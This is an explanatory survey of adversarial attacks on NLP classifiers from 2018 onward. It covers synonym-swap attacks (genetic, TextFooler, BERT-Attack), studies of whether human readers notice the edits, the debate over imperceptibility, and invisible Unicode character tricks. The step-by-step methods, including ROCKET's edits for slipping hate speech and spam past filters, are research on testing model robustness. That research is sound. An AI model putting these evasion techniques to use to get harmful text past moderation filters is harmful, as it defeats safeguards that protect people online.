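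In another of Guo and colleagues' published examples, the attack may have changed the correct label. The first sentence says that pesticide levels should not exceed official limits where these are available. The second originally said that there is "no assigned value" for the maximum concentration in water, and the model correctly classified the pair as a contradiction. The attack changed "no" to "varying", and the model's prediction changed to entailment. A reader might well choose entailment too, since the word that made the sentences conflict is gone. Guo and colleagues count this as a success, although they warn in the same paper that a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

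## Swapping words for synonyms, 2018 to 2020

HotFlip could quickly find word swaps that fooled a classifier, but few of them preserved the sentence's meaning. From 2018, researchers designed attacks that required the altered text to mean the same as the original, instead of trying to make the change too small to notice.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, start from the definition for images, in which the norm of the perturbation must stay below a limit *ε*. To apply a norm to a sentence, they would have to subtract one word from another, which gives no measure of meaning. They therefore replace the limit with three rules: the altered text must have no misspellings, its grammar must be correct, and its meaning must not change significantly. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*,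 put the idea into a formula for a classifier *F*, an original text *X* and an altered text *X*′:

*F*(*X*′) ≠ *F*(*X*), and Sim(*X*′, *X*) ≥ *ε*.

In attacks on images, *ε* is the largest difference the attacker may make, whereas here it is the smallest similarity the attacker must keep. A norm can be computed exactly, but their attack computes Sim with another neural network, which can misjudge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

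### Where the synonyms come from

The words with the nearest embeddings include opposites, such as "west" for "east", so they are not reliable synonyms. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues had developed a remedy in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) for dialogue systems, which must not confuse cheap restaurants with expensive ones. Counter-fitting adjusts trained embeddings to reduce the sum of three penalties. The distance *d* between two words is 1 minus their cosine similarity.

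- For known opposites, the penalty is max(1 − *d*, 0), which pushes them apart.
- For known synonyms, the penalty is *d*, which pulls them together.
- For words that were already close neighbours, the penalty is any increase in *d*, which preserves what the embeddings had captured before.

If two opposites start with a cosine similarity of 0.8, *d* is 0.2 and their penalty is 0.8. The penalty falls to zero when their embeddings are at right angles. Mrkšić and colleagues took 12,802 pairs of opposites and 31,828 pairs of synonyms from two lexical databases. The table shows the nearest neighbours of three words.

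| Word | Before counter-fitting | After counter-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

The opposites are gone, but "BBC" cannot replace "British" in a sentence. Another weakness is that each word has only one embedding, whichever sense the writer meant. In their survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) note that the replacements often fit the wrong sense.

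### The genetic attack

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used counter-fitted embeddings in a black-box attack that needs only the classifier's label probabilities. It relies on a routine that changes one word:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and skipping common articles and prepositions.
2. Find its eight nearest neighbours and discard any that are too far away.
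3. Use a language model to score how well each one fits the surrounding words, and keep the best four.
4. Try each of these in the text and keep the one that gives the target label the highest probability.

The attack runs this routine on the original text 60 times, making one altered copy each time. It then improves the copies over at most 20 rounds of a genetic algorithm, the same method the group's speech attack had used on noisy clips.

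One published example is a film review of about 40 words that includes the phrase "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". The classifier labelled it negative with 78.0% confidence, leaving 22.0% for positive. Alzantot and colleagues published only the original and final text, so the intermediate steps here are invented.

Suppose the routine picks the third "terrible". Its neighbours include "horrible", "awful", "dreadful" and "horrifying", and the language model accepts all four before "choice of actors". Of the four, the attack finds that "horrifying" raises the probability of "positive" the most, to 30%. In another copy, the routine changes "kids" to "youngsters", which raises the probability to 24%. None of the 60 copies reaches 50%, so the attack starts a new round.

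The routine carries the best copy over unchanged and fills the other 59 places with new ones. For each new copy, it draws two parents with probability proportional to their scores, so the 30% copy is 1.25 times as likely to be drawn as the 24% copy. The new copy takes each word from one parent or the other at random, so it has a one in four chance of getting both "horrifying" and "youngsters". The routine then changes one more word, perhaps the first "terrible" to "horrific", and the score rises to 37%.

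The attack stops as soon as the classifier labels a copy positive. In the published result, the attack replaced the three uses of "terrible" with "horrific", "horrific" and "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded", and "kids" with "youngsters". The classifier labels the changed review positive with 59.8% confidence. The attack changed five words, about 12%, which is below the 20% limit. Any reader would still call the review negative. But "the one part I regarded slightly funny" is missing an "as", an error that the language model failed to filter out.

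### Results and the volunteers' judgments

Alzantot and colleagues attacked 1,000 film reviews that an LSTM had classified correctly, and 500 sentence pairs from a natural language inference task. In each pair, the attack could change only the second sentence, and at most 25% of its words.

| Attack | Success rate | Average share of words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one-word routine repeated greedily | 52% | 19% |
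| Film reviews, genetic attack | 97% | 14.7% |
| Natural language inference, genetic attack | 70% | 23% |

The success rate was lower on inference mostly because the text was shorter. The second sentences averaged nine words, so the limit usually allowed only two changes, while the reviews had up to 100 words. The greedy version would never have succeeded within that limit.

In some of the published inference examples, the attack changes a sentence's meaning but not the correct label. In one, the first sentence describes a girl in yellow shorts fishing at a pond. The second originally says that a girl in a dress looks off a cliff, and the attack changes "dress" to "skirt" and "cliff" to "ravine". A skirt is not a dress, but both versions contradict the first sentence, so the classifier is still wrong to change its answer to "entailment".

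In a study by Alzantot and colleagues, twenty volunteers read 100 altered film reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. The paper gives no figure for unaltered reviews, so ordinary disagreement may explain part of the remaining 7.7%. The volunteers also compared 100 altered reviews with the originals, rating each pair from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, which the researchers interpreted as a small perceived difference. But that is close to the middle of the scale, so the volunteers evidently noticed the changes. The study gives good evidence that the altered reviews kept their original label, but much weaker evidence that they read the same as the originals.

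Alzantot and colleagues found that adversarial training did not help. They made 1,000 adversarial examples from the training reviews, added them to the 25,000 originals and trained a new classifier. It classified nearly all the added examples correctly but was no harder to attack on new reviews. They attributed this to the variety of changes the attack made. The test was modest, though. Adversarial examples made up less than 4% of the training data, and the researchers had made them all against the old classifier, whereas Mądry and colleagues had made new examples against the current network at every step of training.

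### TextFooler

The genetic attack chooses words to change mostly at random. TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, starts with the words that matter most to the classifier. It is also a black-box attack that needs label probabilities. To measure a word's importance, it deletes the word and records how far the probability of the right label falls:

importance of *w* = *P*(right label, full text) − *P*(right label, text without *w*).

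If the deletion already changes the predicted label, the attack adds the rise in the new label's probability. It then takes the words in order of importance, skipping very common ones such as "the", and does the following for each:

1. List up to 50 words whose counter-fitted embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original word.
2. Keep those that are the same part of speech.
3. Put each one into the text and keep those for which the new text is similar enough to the old. To measure this, the attack uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector.
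4. If any remaining word changes the classifier's label, choose the one that leaves the text most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise choose the one that most lowers the probability of the right label, and go on to the next word.

TextFooler never revisits a word, so the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. Replacing one word can be enough to change a classifier's prediction. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), TextFooler changed "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor", and a BERT classifier's prediction switched from positive with 99% confidence to negative with 100% confidence.

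Jin and colleagues tested BERT on 1,000 texts from each dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence (MR) | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Film reviews, full length (IMDB) | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News topics (AG News) | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
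| Fake news detection | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| Natural language inference (SNLI) | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

A classifier gets some texts wrong even before an attack, so its accuracy afterward differs from the attack's failure rate. On IMDB, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, which means the attack succeeded on 85% of the reviews BERT had classified correctly.

The order in which words were replaced made a large difference. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words in a random order, BERT still classified 68.3% of the one-sentence reviews correctly, instead of 11.5%. Removing the similarity check lowered accuracy on those reviews only a little further, to 6.2%, but made the replacements worse. In "their computer animated faces are very expressive", the last word became "affective" with the check and "diction" without it.

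The check can also let small shifts in meaning add up, because the published algorithm compares each new text with the latest altered version rather than the original. On SNLI, the final similarity to the original averaged only 0.45, on a scale where identical sentences score 1. Jin and colleagues warn that the encoder is less reliable on very short sentences.

TextFooler's adversarial examples transferred only moderately well between models. BERT was still 87.9% accurate on IMDB reviews altered to fool an LSTM, but when SNLI sentences were altered to fool one inference model, the other models' accuracy ranged from 49.4% to 67.7%.

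Two native English speakers judged 100 altered texts from each of two tasks.

| Judgment | Film reviews (LSTM) | Natural language inference (BERT) |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar of originals, from 1 to 5 | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar of altered texts | 4.01 | 4.27 |
| Same label for original and altered text | 92% | 85% |
| Similarity of meaning, from 0 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

By these figures, most of the altered texts are valid adversarial examples, although other teams that later re-examined the attack were less satisfied. Jin and colleagues describe three kinds of error. "One man shows the ransom money" became "One man testify the ransom money", which uses the wrong sense of "show". A man who was "biking" became a man who "is motorcycle", which is ungrammatical. When the first sentence of a pair says that a kid is running, changing the second from "a kid is running" to "a girl is running" changes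 the right answer from "entailment" to "neutral". The same swap would be harmless in a film review, so whether two words are close enough in meaning depends on the task.

### Better orders and better candidates

Ren and colleagues changed how the attack orders the words. A word can be important to the classifier and still have no synonym that affects it. They therefore find the best replacement for every word first, then rank the words by

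(weight for the word's importance) × (fall in the right label's probability after the best replacement).

Suppose that hiding "awful" lowers the probability by 0.30 and replacing it with its best synonym lowers it by 0.02, while hiding "plot" lowers it by 0.10 and replacing it with its best synonym lowers it by 0.25. TextFooler would start with "awful", while this attack would start with "plot". On IMDB, this attack cut an LSTM's accuracy from 84.86% to 2.00% by changing 3.38% of the words. Ranking words by importance alone cut accuracy to 3.93% and changed 4.68% of the words.

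They took their synonyms from WordNet, as Dalvi and colleagues had done against spam filters. They also allowed the attack to replace a name with another of the same type, choosing the one that appears most often in texts with other labels. This rule is a problem because it inserts evidence for the wrong answer. In one example, the attack changes a review's classification from negative to positive by changing the writer's rating from "1/10" to "7". The rest of the review is still hostile and includes a plea not to watch the film, but a reader would reasonably take the rating into account too.

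*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) takes candidate replacements from BERT instead of a fixed list of synonyms. BERT was trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides of a gap. The attack gives BERT the complete sentence and takes its most probable words at each position. It leaves the original word visible because, if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. One run of BERT supplies candidates for every position, and they suit the context. The table compares attacks on a BERT classifier for IMDB reviews.

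| Attack | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per review | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 | 2,582 |
| TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 42.4 |
| BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 | 16.0 |

The figures for the genetic attack come from only 50 reviews. Alzantot and colleagues had reported 43.5 seconds per successful attack, but they used a smaller classifier and cut reviews to 100 words.

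A word that fits the context need not mean the same as the original. BERT readily proposes opposites, so Li and colleagues removed known antonyms when they attacked sentiment classifiers. They acknowledge that some unsuitable words still get through. Three people judged 100 originals and 100 altered texts from each of two tasks. Their accuracy fell from 91% to 85% on film reviews and from 90% to 70% on natural language inference. Li and colleagues suggest that the inference pairs became harder because the two sentences no longer shared the same words. The attack may also have changed the right answer in some pairs.

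### The four parts of an attack

By 2020, it was clear that these attacks shared most of their design. Morris and colleagues built TextAttack, a software library that assembles an attack from four interchangeable parts. The goal defines what counts as success, such as any wrong label. The transformation lists the allowed edits. The constraints rule out edited texts that break a rule. The search method sets which edits to try and in what order. Morris and colleagues rebuilt 16 published attacks this way, often by adding only one or two new parts. They based TextAttack partly on cleverhans, a library of attacks on image classifiers, though cleverhans implements each attack separately.

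Every attack in the table is meant to make a model predict a wrong label. The first row describes projected gradient descent, the standard attack on images.

| Attack | Allowed edits | Constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | Any new pixel values | Largest change per pixel | Gradient steps, with projection back into the limit |
| Alzantot and colleagues | Neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | Share of words changed, embedding distance, language-model score | Genetic algorithm |
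| Jin and colleagues | Neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | Embedding similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, most important words first |
| Ren and colleagues | WordNet synonyms, names of the same type | None beyond the list itself | Greedy, by importance and effect |
| Li and colleagues | Words proposed by BERT | Share of words changed, sentence similarity | Greedy, most important words first |

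The goal is the same as in image attacks. The constraints correspond to the perturbation budget, and the search to the gradient steps. The list of allowed edits has no counterpart, because an image attacker can change any pixel by any amount within the budget.

*GenAttack*, the same group's attack on images (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), uses nearly the same genetic algorithm as their text attack, but its mutation step adds random noise to pixels and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. This step needs no dictionary, embeddings or language model. Combining two images is also safe, because if every pixel in both is within the limit, every pixel in the mixture is too.

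In text, an attacker cannot shrink an unacceptable synonym until it becomes acceptable, and can only discard it and try another. Two acceptable edits can also clash. In one published example of the genetic attack, a review's "quite honestly" became "utterly frankly". Each replacement is a fair synonym, but the combination is unnatural. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) points out that the original genetic attack combined texts without checking that the result met the attack's constraints.

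### What the choice of edits does to the success rate

Splitting attacks into four parts let researchers change one part and hold the others fixed. Earlier comparisons had often changed several at once. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler beat the genetic attack on IMDB, with a 99.7% success rate and 5.1% of words changed, compared with 97% and 14.7% for the genetic attack. But as Yoo and colleagues note, the two attacks used different constraints, so the result does not show which had the better search method.

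A 40-word review with eight possible replacements per word has about 10³⁸ altered versions. Yoo and colleagues compared methods for searching through that many versions, giving each method the same edits and constraints. The table gives success rates against BERT on Yelp reviews for three sources of replacement words, each with its own similarity checks. HowNet is a database that breaks words down into basic units of meaning. Particle swarm optimisation, like the genetic algorithm, improves a population of texts, but it pulls each text towards the best found so far.

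| Search | Counter-fitted embeddings | WordNet | HowNet | Queries with WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% | 53.9% | 72.3% | 118 |
| Words ranked by deletion, as in TextFooler | 33.7% | 54.3% | 91.9% | 238 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 62.1% | 89.3% | 8,257 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% | 67.3% | 95.6% | 9,674 |
| Particle swarm optimisation | 47.2% | 74.9% | 96.6% | 28,971 |

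The genetic algorithm was usually a poor choice. It needed more queries than beam search in 11 of 15 comparisons and succeeded more often in only one. Alzantot and colleagues had shown that it beat their greedy routine, but that routine chose which words to replace at random.

The source of the replacements mattered more than the search. With HowNet, even a random order succeeded 72.3% of the time, while the best search with counter-fitted embeddings managed 47.2%. Morris and colleagues saw a similar effect when they re-ran the genetic attack on IMDB and got a success rate of 73%, compared with the 97% that Alzantot and colleagues had reported. Morris and colleagues had expected a lower rate because their version compared each replacement with the original word instead of the latest one. An attack can therefore succeed more often by searching better or by accepting worse synonyms, and the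 success rate alone is not enough to tell which.

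## Tests of whether readers notice, from 2018

The synonym attacks allowed visible changes as long as the meaning stayed the same. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which real attackers need to hide their changes at all. They looked for a real product or service where an attack would work only if nobody could tell the altered input from the original, and did not find a convincing one. Their co-authors included Goodfellow, whose fast gradient sign method had helped to make small perturbations the standard case.

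### Which attackers need a hidden change

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so that nobody can tell | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Any input that looks or sounds real to a person | Audio in an advertisement that controls a voice assistant |
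| Any input that carries the required content | Spam, or malware that still runs |
| Any input at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Someone pirating a boxing match has to get past software that compares streams with the copyrighted broadcast. Viewers want to see the match and don't mind if the pirate crops the picture or films it off a television screen, and real pirates do both. These viewers are on the attacker's side, but in other cases the people watching are neutral bystanders, or guards whom the attacker also has to fool.

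Attackers can still gain from a hidden change, which is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone notices it. But an attacker who can't find one can use a visible change or start from a different input. Papers on image defences often mentioned self-driving cars that misread a slightly altered stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that knocking the sign over is much easier and always works.

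They also objected to using norms to measure what people see. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, but for most photographs it is a large change in any of the usual norms. They criticized only research that claimed to improve security, and accepted that there are other reasons to study small perturbations.

### Four constraints for text

Morris, Lifland and colleagues, whose group also built TextAttack, adapted these categories to language in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020). They observed that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable, so they defined a successful adversarial example as one that fools the model and meets a set of constraints that depend on the situation. They illustrated four kinds of constraint with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

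- **Meaning.** Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks this constraint.
- **Grammar.** "Shall I compares thee" breaks it, though the meaning is still clear.
- **Overlap.** This limits how many characters may differ, so it rules out heavy misspelling such as "5umm3r's".
- **Non-suspicion.** "Am I gonna compare thee" is grammatical and means the same, but a reader may suspect that someone has tampered with it, because Shakespeare never used "gonna".

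Few attackers need all four. A plagiarist has to hand in grammatical work, while someone who shares an illegal PDF doesn't need to hide the changes from readers. An edit can also change the correct label without changing the meaning. For example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the right answer if the task is to tell modern from Early Modern English.

Morris and colleagues then tested whether the genetic attack and TextFooler, the two best-known synonym attacks, met the constraints they were supposed to meet. For each attack and dataset, they took 100 successful examples and collected ten judgments of each from online workers. The workers saw the original and altered text side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) whether the changes preserved the meaning. Morris and colleagues required an average of at least 4 ("agree").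 TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70.

Jin and colleagues had reported a similarity of 0.91 out of 1 for TextFooler's film reviews. Morris and colleagues think the wording of the question explains much of the difference. People asked how similar two sentences are tend to give a high score when most of the words match, even if the remaining words change the meaning. In one successful attack, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its answer from positive to negative, but a reader might well judge the new version negative too.

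An automatic grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors people rarely make. Across 3,115 examples, "a" or "an" appeared before a plural 20 times in the original text and 294 times in the altered text.

To test non-suspicion, Morris and colleagues mixed TextFooler's one-sentence film reviews with an equal number of real ones and asked workers which had been altered by a computer. The workers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 57% of the altered reviews and wrongly suspected 18.6% of the real ones. The 43% they missed could be enough for an attacker who posts many reviews.

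### Constraints that match people's judgment

Morris and colleagues next built a stricter version of TextFooler that kept its search method. They asked workers whether swapping one word for another preserved a sentence's meaning, and used their answers to set the minimum similarity between two word embeddings at 0.9. They set the minimum similarity between whole sentences at 0.98 in the same way. A grammar checker rejected any edit that introduced an error. The table shows the results against BERT. Workers did not rate the two inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI.

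| Dataset | Meaning rating, original TextFooler | Meaning rating, stricter version | Success rate, original TextFooler | Success rate, stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| One-sentence film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

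Workers also found the new examples harder to spot, and their accuracy at telling real reviews from altered ones fell to 58.8%.

The limit on word similarity reduced the success rate the most. Without it, the rate on IMDB went back up to 87.1%. The rate was 45.0% without the sentence limit and 15.0% without the grammar check, which was barely above the rate with all three.

Morris and colleagues concluded that language models are fairly robust to synonym attacks that actually preserve meaning and grammar. They give strong evidence that the original success rates counted many invalid examples, but weaker evidence of how robust the models are, because a strict threshold also rejects valid examples. TextFooler had made BERT change a negative review to positive by replacing "a passable date film" with "a presentable date film", which arguably keeps the meaning, but the stricter attack found no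 adversarial example for that review. As Carlini and Wagner had said of images, an attack may fail because it is weak rather than because the model is robust. An attack with a better source of paraphrases might succeed more often under the same constraints.

### The same constraints for both searches

TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than the genetic algorithm's, but this did not show whether its greedy search was better. Morris and colleagues ran both searches under identical constraints on 1,000 one-sentence film reviews.

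| Constraints | Greedy search, as in TextFooler | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Stricter version | 10.6% | 12.0% |

The genetic algorithm did better both times, so TextFooler's apparent lead came from accepting worse synonyms. The 1.4-point difference under the strict constraints is small enough to be chance, but the 3.9-point difference probably isn't. With TextFooler's constraints, the genetic algorithm also needed 3,226 queries per review, compared with 77 for TextFooler's greedy search. An attacker who pays for each query might still choose the greedy search.

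### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Most published attacks had been checked by very few people. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, counted between two and six judges for most word-based attacks, and none for some. Exceptions included *T3* (2019), which used 533 online workers and concluded that people were much less sensitive to its adversarial examples than models were. But each team mainly tested its own attack, with its own questions.

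Dyrmishi and colleagues asked 378 adults the same questions about nine word-based attacks. The attacks had all fooled classifiers trained on film reviews or Yelp reviews, and no text was longer than 50 words. Each participant first read five altered and five original texts, one at a time and in random order. They labelled each text as positive or negative, judged its grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. No participant saw both versions of the same text in this part. Later they saw four more altered texts and had to pick out the changed words, knowing how many there were. They then compared these texts with the originals.

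The table gives the results for the first part. FGA is a faster version of the genetic attack.

| Texts | Participants gave the original label | Participants suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| All altered texts | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Ren and colleagues' attack | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| Particle swarm optimisation | 63.5% | 68.5% |
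| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |

BAE and CLARE, like BERT-Attack, take their replacements from a model trained to fill in missing words. Participants agreed with the original label for BAE and CLARE only slightly more often than chance, so the correct label had changed in many of the texts counted as successful attacks. The two attacks were also among the less suspicious, because a word that fits its context reads naturally even if it reverses the meaning. TextFooler, by contrast, usually kept the label, but most readers could tell that something was wrong.

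Participants disagreed with the original label for 28.1% of altered texts, but also for 11.2% of the originals. The alterations therefore account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement. Participants suspected altered texts about as often as the workers in Morris and colleagues' study, who had recognised 57% of the reviews TextFooler had altered.

Grammar mattered less than researchers had assumed. Participants suspected a computer 44.6% of the time when they saw grammatical errors in an altered text and 73.0% of the time when they saw none, perhaps because they took mistakes as a sign of a human writer. Clarity predicted their suspicions much better. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they called "not clear" and 25.5% of those they called "very clear".

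Participants were also more suspicious of texts with more altered words, but the number of altered words had no measurable effect on whether they gave the original label. This is a problem for attacks that limit the share of words they change, because the limit may make a text look more natural without preserving its correct label.

Even when they knew how many words had changed, participants found only 52.4% of them, so a reader can suspect a text without knowing what is wrong with it. The researchers said at the start of the questionnaire that a program might have replaced some words, which may have made participants more suspicious. They also chose texts evenly across different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words, so heavily altered texts may be more common in the study than in the attacks' usual output.

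### Degrees of suspicion

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how sure a reader is, so in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) asked online workers to rate about 3,000 short film reviews on a five-point scale. The scale ran from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the review, with no alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it).

| Texts | Average suspicion | Rated 4 or 5 |
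|---|---|---|
| Originals | 2.05 | 17% |
| Genetic attack | 2.23 | 21% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% |
| Random misspellings and typing errors | 2.55 | 30% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% |

Readers in this study were much less suspicious than those in the two earlier ones. The average ratings for the genetic attack and TextFooler fell just short of a statistically significant difference from the average for the originals. Tonni and colleagues note that if every rating above 1 counts as suspicion, the figure for altered texts rises to 71%, closer to the 60.3% that Dyrmishi and colleagues found. But the same rule marks 61% of the originals as suspicious, compared with 21% in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, so it does not reconcile the two studies. The studies also differ in which attacks raised the most suspicion. BAE was less suspicious than TextFooler in the earlier study but more suspicious in this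 one, and Tonni and colleagues could not explain why.

Some of the variation comes from the readers. Three workers rated each of 315 reviews, and all three gave the same score to only 43. Expectations also had some effect. When Tonni and colleagues told a new group that most of the reviews had been altered, the average rating rose from 2.35 to 2.60, for original and altered reviews alike.

They then compared the ratings with eleven automatic measures of how similar an altered text is to its original. The correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.02, where 0 means no relationship. Requiring an attack to keep a high similarity score therefore does not ensure that readers will find the text unsuspicious, because a reader who has never seen the original cannot judge how much it has changed.

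Non-suspicion can be estimated automatically, though. Tonni and colleagues trained a model on the ratings, and its predictions correlated with people's scores at 0.515. They added it to TextFooler as an extra constraint and tested it on 23 reviews that TextFooler had altered in an especially suspicious way. Workers were asked which of two altered versions a person had written, and they preferred the constrained version for 18 of the 23 reviews. The test was small and used selected texts, but it shows that an attacker can aim directly for natural writing.

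### The case for visible edits

These studies count an attack as a failure if it makes readers suspicious. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that this is often wrong. Someone who wants to post an insult on a website has to get it past the filter and have people understand it. If the filter misses "foo lish", the attack can succeed even though readers notice the stray space.

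They separate four uses of adversarial examples: exposing security risks, testing models on unusual inputs, explaining how models decide, and providing extra training data. Small, natural changes matter for some of these, such as training data. For security, they rank the attacker's goals of fooling the filter, keeping the harmful message and using few queries above making few changes and writing well.

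To test this, they collected ten datasets on problems such as spam, fake reviews and hate speech, which they called Advbench. They also wrote a simple attack, ROCKET, based on real users' tricks. It first adds harmless words, such as "peace", to the beginning or end of the text, choosing words common in texts the filter lets through. It then inserts spaces or symbols into words, or deletes, swaps or replaces letters, until the filter passes the text. The attacker sees only whether the filter passes or blocks each text. The table shows the success rate of three attacks on BERT, with the average number of queries in brackets.

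| Task | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech and offensive tweets | 10.4% (78) | 56.8% (139) | 72.4% (19) |
| Computer-written product reviews | 18.2% (360) | 94.6% (401) | 97.2% (37) |
| Sensitive information in emails | 23.9% (95) | 90.3% (141) | 84.5% (21) |
| Satirical news | 2.9% (1,889) | 30.6% (5,102) | 4.4% (324) |
| Spam (Enron emails) | 0.1% (682) | 1.4% (2,955) | 6.5% (57) |

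People then rated how well successful examples preserved the harmful message, from 0 to 2. On toxic comments, ROCKET scored 1.98, TextFooler 0.87 and BERT-Attack 0.35. BERT-Attack often got insults past the filter by replacing the words that made them insulting.

The comparison puts the synonym attacks at a disadvantage, because they were designed to use the model's probabilities and had no access to them here. Chen and colleagues reply that a real filter doesn't reveal its probabilities. ROCKET also failed almost completely against spam and news filters, so visible edits don't guarantee success. Chen and colleagues tested only one model.

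### Three positions and their replies

Researchers who want to keep imperceptibility as a requirement argue that many harmful texts have to fool people as well as filters. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues accept visible errors in examples meant for training a more robust model, but want practical attacks to go unnoticed and to preserve grammar and meaning. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls imperceptibility necessary and enforces it with automatic measures, because human judges are slow and expensive. Dyrmishi and colleagues, who want human judges to test it, give the example of a phishing email so awkwardly worded that the recipient doesn't trust it. Supporters of this requirement can answer the view that an unchanged meaning is enough by citing TextFooler's "Gargantuan character interaction", which is still praise but hardly anyone would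 write it. They can also point out that Chen and colleagues, who disagree with them, concede that spam and fake news get a better response when they read naturally.

The second position is that an edit must preserve the text's meaning, not that it must go unnoticed. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes these as two kinds of imperceptibility, one semantic and one visual. The argument for the semantic kind is that if the meaning changes, the model's new label may be correct, even if nobody noticed the edit. BAE's results support this, because its texts looked fairly natural but often no longer fit their original label. The reply to Chen and colleagues is that they need this condition too, because preserving the harmful message is one of their own top priorities.

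Researchers who would drop the requirement that changes be imperceptible start from what attackers do. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) considers synonym and paraphrase attacks implausible for spammers and social-media users, and tests misspellings and similar changes instead. Chen and colleagues cite security research that found people promoting illegal goods online use only simple tricks. The best argument against requiring that readers not notice a change is that a reader who notices the space in "foo lish" has still received the insult. The reply to those who require the whole meaning to stay the same is that an attacker only has to preserve the part of the message that matters. A rule that compares whole sentences would reject a threat with a cheerful sentence added at the end, although the threat is intact. Gilmer and colleagues go further, pointing out that a spammer can write a completely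 new advertisement, with no original to stay close to.

Much of this disagreement disappears once the attacker's purpose is clear. A fake review has to look genuine, an insult only has to be legible, and a test of whether a classifier understands language doesn't require an attacker or a deceived reader. In all three cases the right answer has to stay the same, the condition that several popular attacks broke most often. Researchers still tend to combine the criteria. *Q-FAKER* (2025) takes its tasks from Advbench but also scores its examples on similarity to the original, fluency and grammatical errors.

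### Characters that nobody can see

The whole dispute assumes that readers can see an edit to a text if they look. Boucher and colleagues showed in 2021 that this is not always true. According to *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), they made sentences that look identical to the originals but still fool language classifiers. They used the fact that a computer stores text as a series of numbered characters, in a standard called Unicode, and that different series can look the same on a screen. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), which applies the idea to program code, describes four ways to do this:

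- **Look-alikes.** The Cyrillic "а" replaces the Latin "a".
- **Invisible characters.** A character with no width goes inside a word.
- **Direction controls.** A hidden character makes the software display the next letters from right to left, so that the stored letters "yap" appear as "pay".
- **Deletion controls.** A stored backspace hides the letter before it, so that "payx" followed by a backspace appears as "pay".

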